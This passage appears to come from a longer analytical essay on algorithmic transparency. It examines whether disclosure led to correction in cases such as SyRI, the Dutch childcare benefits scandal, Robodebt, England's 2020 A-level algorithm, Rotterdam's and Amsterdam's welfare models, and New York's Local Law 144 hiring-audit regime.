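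Kaminski and Malgieri (2021) try to connect the individual right with oversight of whole systems in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*. The GDPR already requires organisations to assess the risks of high-risk data processing before they begin it. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest using these assessments to produce explanations at several levels, for the person affected, for groups who may suffer similar harm, and for the public. An applicant could then compare the reasons for her refusal with what the bank had written about its model before using it. But the GDPR does not generally require organisations to publish these assessments, so she would usually need the bank's cooperation or a regulator's help to see one.

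## What followed when systems were made visible

Transparency laws are based on the assumption that somebody will act on what they learn. That assumption has been tested in several systems, usually when a court, a journalist or an angry public found out how they worked. One system was out of use within days, while another ran for about three years after its main fault became widely known.

### SyRI and the cost of secrecy

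The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It linked files from several public bodies, covering up to 17 categories of personal data, and added points for each sign of risk. If someone's total passed a cut-off, the ministry could send a "risk report" to other agencies and keep it on file for up to two years. People could ask to see the register of these reports, but nobody had to tell them they were in it.

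Several civil society groups sued the government in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court ruled almost two years later, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The government had argued that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The judges said they could not tell whether this was true, because the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret from them too. It feared that citizens who knew the indicators would change their behaviour. Companies use the same argument to protect their models, but in this case the secrecy contributed to the government's defeat.

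The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life. But without insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for its secrecy, the court could not conclude that SyRI's intrusion was proportionate. It also could not check whether SyRI had picked up a bias against poor people or immigrants, which was a real risk because the government had used the system only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas. The court also based its ruling on the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project.

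The claimants never learned how SyRI worked. They had also asked for the risk models, but the court refused and referred them to a separate procedure in the administrative courts. Defenders of transparency can say that the system was stopped because it lacked transparency, while critics can say that the claimants won without an explanation of the model.

The court dismissed as inadmissible the claims of two individuals and a national council representing benefit clients, but ruled for the other organisations that had sued. The ruling also depended on a right to private life that binds the state, so a bank's customers could not simply use the same argument against a secret credit model. European data protection law does give them other rights.

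### The childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay whole years of benefits, sometimes over small mistakes in their paperwork. Its risk-scoring model counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) report that tens of thousands of families were falsely accused and that the accusations drove many households into poverty or deeper into it.

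Parents could appeal, but for years the highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's strict reading of the law. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament kept demanding documents, and a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government resigned the following month. Many families were still waiting for compensation years later.

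An explanation of the risk score might have shown a parent why the authority had picked her, and the role of nationality would have given her a strong reason to complain. But the explanation would not have changed the rule that made her repay everything. That rule did much of the damage, and it would have done the same to a parent an official had picked by hand. Only parliament and the courts could change it, and both took years to do so.

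### Robodebt, a rule anyone could read

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm even though its rule, the income averaging that Vredenburgh discusses, was readable. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigned her $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. She therefore appeared to have earned $13,000 while claiming benefits, and the government sent her a debt notice.

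Officials had reason to know that this was unlawful before they began. According to the Law Society Journal, the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The scheme started the next year anyway. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and a $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. By then, according to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more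 than 500,000, perhaps because it also counts people who never paid.

Vredenburgh points out that publicity did help people dispute their debts, but each success cancelled one debt and left the rule in place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal hearing such disputes publish its important first-instance decisions, and that officials alert senior staff to significant ones. Without publication, recipients who win cannot easily help others dispute similar debts.

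The public could read the rule but not the legal advice, which was more damaging. Only a body with strong legal powers could get the government's files. The Royal Commission issued 200 notices demanding information and 180 demanding documents, and received more than 958,000 documents in response, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). But it began work in August 2022, almost three years after the government had abandoned averaging, so it could establish responsibility but was too late to prevent any debts.

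Several of its 57 recommendations would increase transparency by having departments explain in plain language how they automate decisions and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Others would give people more power to act on what they learn, such as a clear path to review, a body that can audit automated systems, and a stronger right for the Ombudsman to obtain information. The recommendation closest to what went wrong, which doesn't mention algorithms, is that ministers considering a new policy should receive any legal advice on whether it needs a change in the law.

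In 2026 the government was preparing legislation to exempt compensation for about 125,000 robodebt victims from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

### The A-level algorithm

England's A-level grading algorithm was also fairly easy to understand. The exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades from each school's past results and its teachers' rankings of their pupils. It published the grades and a long technical report on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. A brilliant pupil at a school with weak past results could miss a top grade because pupils there did not usually get one. For very small classes, Ofqual relied more on the teachers' own grades, and this tended to favour private schools. After students protested,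 the government withdrew the algorithm's grades on 17 August and let pupils have their teachers' grades instead.

Pamuk uses the case to show that the public can judge a system by its goals and effects. The case supports her fairly well, because people objected to letting a school's history limit a pupil's grade, and a better explanation of the calculation would not have answered that objection. The technical report helped specialists explain the advantage of small classes, but most pupils did not need it, since they could compare their grade with the one their teachers had expected.

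Robodebt's rule was at least as simple, so simplicity cannot explain why the British grading system was abandoned so much faster. Pupils from every social class got their results on the same morning, with university places at stake. Robodebt's victims received their letters one at a time, and many people suspected them of cheating. The British government could also reverse its decision more easily because it already had the teachers' grades. Robodebt was a budget measure, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records, and ending it meant giving up money that the Australian government expected to recover.

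### What explanations could have caught in Rotterdam

Unlike these two rules, Rotterdam's welfare model needed XAI to make it readable. The city used it to help choose which benefit recipients to re-examine, and in 2019 it prompted 22% of fraud investigations. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, and it used 315 features, including age, missed appointments and relationships.

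Rotterdam's audit office first disclosed the model in 2021, in a report that criticised the lack of clear responsibility for it, and the city stopped using it the same year. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published the model, its code and its training data. The journalists found that it performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups far more often than expected. They had contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. Its model then became the best-known example of a bad welfare algorithm, which may discourage other cities from being as open.

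Buszydlik and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked how much XAI could have helped. They mapped the teams that ran the system and used a safety engineering method to identify five ways it could go wrong. They then assumed that the explanations would be ideal. The table summarises their analysis.

| What could go wrong | What explanations could do about it |
|---|---|
| The data are poor, biased or irrelevant | Prompt officials to think about the inputs, but people have to decide which ones are legitimate |
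| Staff cannot interpret or correct the scores | Reveal some of the model's patterns and cases that need attention |
| Recipients do not know that a model selected them | Nothing, because the city has to tell them |
| Recipients cannot complain effectively | Give them understandable reasons and ways to lower their risk score |
| The model keeps selecting people whom the city has already cleared | Almost nothing, because officials have to limit repeat investigations |

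They conclude that XAI could reasonably reduce only two of the five hazards, apparently the second and the fourth. Even for those two, the practical results were discouraging. When they tried a standard method for generating counterfactuals on the Rotterdam model, some of its suggestions changed as many as 70 features. Checking combinations of features for bias would also have been laborious, because there are 49,455 possible pairs, and the single-mother profile that the journalists tested involved about five features.

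In their view, switching to a simpler kind of model would not have solved this, because nobody can follow a formula with 315 inputs. Rudin could fairly reply that such a formula is not an interpretable model. A list of three or four rules might have embarrassed the city into dropping the model's more subjective features. But it would not have told recipients that a model had selected them, or stopped the city from investigating the same innocent person twice. The most revealing failure was that Rotterdam had built tools to test whether the model treated groups differently, but its operators never actively used them.

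The study is a thought experiment about a real system. The researchers did not test the effect of adding explanations to the model, and they relied on public documents because the city declined their interview request. Two out of five also does not measure how much harm XAI could prevent, because the hazards may differ greatly in importance and other analysts might have divided them differently.

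### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam set out to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its Smart Check system was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. It used only 15 features and a type of model that lets people see how much each one contributes. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council opposed the idea. When tests showed that the model wrongly flagged too many people from migrant backgrounds, the developers adjusted the training data.

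The city then tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023. The model was still biased, but in a different way. It wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. Amsterdam abandoned it later that year. The city also gave journalists unusual access to the project, so outsiders can study the failure.

Smart Check shows how openness can help inside an organisation. Officials could see what the model used, but they discovered that it did not work when they compared its results across groups and with their own staff's decisions. They stopped using it, though nobody forced them to. The recipients' council could object but had no veto, so stopping depended on politicians' willingness to accept bad news about their own project. A less conscientious city could have kept the model after running the same tests. Buszydlik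 and colleagues describe Dutch public administration as a favourable setting for such systems, where cities such as Amsterdam and Rotterdam tend to build in safeguards.

### New York's disclosure law

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make private employers' systems visible before a scandal. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that the tools are in use.

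The audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

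For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers, finding audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a conclusion that people reached in another way. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers the way they use a tool.

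The study calls this situation "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Employers with bad results also have a good reason not to publish them. Fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours in total finding the audits and extracting the data, partly because the city keeps no public collection of them. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

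Most of the audits reported no ratios below 0.8, but many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose 50 more people in the example above applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would be 50 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. When they accounted for such gaps, Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fail the four-fifths rule.

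Enforcement has been weak as well. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints, although applicants can rarely know whether the law covers the tool that rejected them. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's audit of the department's work up to June 2025. When the auditors called the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes, including demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate.

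The law affected some employers even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools. That may have spared applicants from biased software, but it may also have returned them to human recruiters, whose selection rates nobody has to publish.

### What the successful challenges shared

The table puts the seven cases side by side.

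| Case | What outsiders could see | Who could force a change | What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | That a secret risk model existed | A court | The court set the legislation aside | 22 months from summons to judgment |
| Childcare benefits | The families' treatment, later internal documents | Parliament | The government resigned | More than three years after the Ombudsman's criticism |
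| Robodebt | The averaging rule | The Federal Court | The scheme ended, and victims won a settlement | About three years after heavy public criticism |
| A-level grades | The method and every pupil's result | The government, under public pressure | Pupils got their teachers' grades | Four days |
| Rotterdam | An audit report, later the model and data | The city | The city stopped using the model | Within the year of the audit report |
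| Amsterdam | The design, later the test results | The city | The city dropped the model | Within the year of the pilot |
| Local Law 144 | Audits that employers considered necessary | A city agency that relied on complaints | The agency promised better enforcement | 29 months from the law's start to the comptroller's audit |

Organised groups mattered in most of the successful challenges. Associations and a union fought SyRI, and pupils could protest together because they had all received their grades at once. The Royal Commission singled out the public interest role of legal aid commissions and community legal centres during Robodebt. These groups could pay for lawyers, compare many people's experiences and continue after a single complainant would have given up. They resemble the critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman describe, but they got results when a court, parliament or minister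 could act on what they said.

Visible effects on whole groups also helped to stop systems. They led to the withdrawal of the A-level algorithm, but they were not always necessary, since the court stopped SyRI without knowing whether it discriminated. New York requires employers to publish group effects, but the law doesn't define an unacceptable result, so an applicant who finds an impact ratio of 0.6 still has to bring a case under a different law.

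Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where its recipients can understand and use it. Much of the transparency that Local Law 144 has produced is nominal. Robodebt had effective transparency by the end of 2016, at least about its rule, because critics understood the fault and people used that knowledge to dispute their debts. Yet the government could ignore them until a case reached the Federal Court.

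Seven cases cannot show how often transparency works. Most are famous because something went badly wrong, and a company that quietly corrects its model after a customer's question will not become famous for it. Four come from the Netherlands and five concern public benefits, so they are weak evidence about banks or insurers. We also cannot know whether Robodebt would have ended sooner with a stronger Ombudsman. Press coverage, elections and lawsuits often coincide, so it is hard to tell which of them forced a government to act.

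The cases are better evidence against sweeping claims than for them. Robodebt shows that a readable rule is not enough to stop a harmful system, and SyRI shows that challengers can win without seeing the model. But the Dutch court in SyRI gave a lot of weight to the lack of transparency, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that transparency makes no difference.

### Public registers of algorithms

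To learn how often disclosure leads to correction, researchers would need to sample from a list that includes unremarkable systems as well as those that caused scandals. The Dutch government's national Algorithm Register is close to such a list. Buszydlik and colleagues counted 674 algorithms in it at the end of 2024. Eighty processed data for social welfare, and 28 of those were for detecting fraud. A researcher could pick 50 entries at random and find out whether anyone had questioned them, who had answered and whether anything had changed.

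A system can be publicly listed and still be unaccountable. The Dutch government announced every SyRI project in its official gazette without saying which facts would make someone a suspect. A register entry would be more useful if it also included the name of the official responsible and instructions for making a complaint.

New York City still lacks a complete inventory of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, according to the state comptroller. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) covers the comptroller's second review, which found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. The city's annual report in March listed a record number of tools, but it relies on agencies to report their own.

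The city council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to analyse these tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. By August the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing further about the office's work, and New Yorkers still had no formal way to raise a concern about an algorithm on the list.
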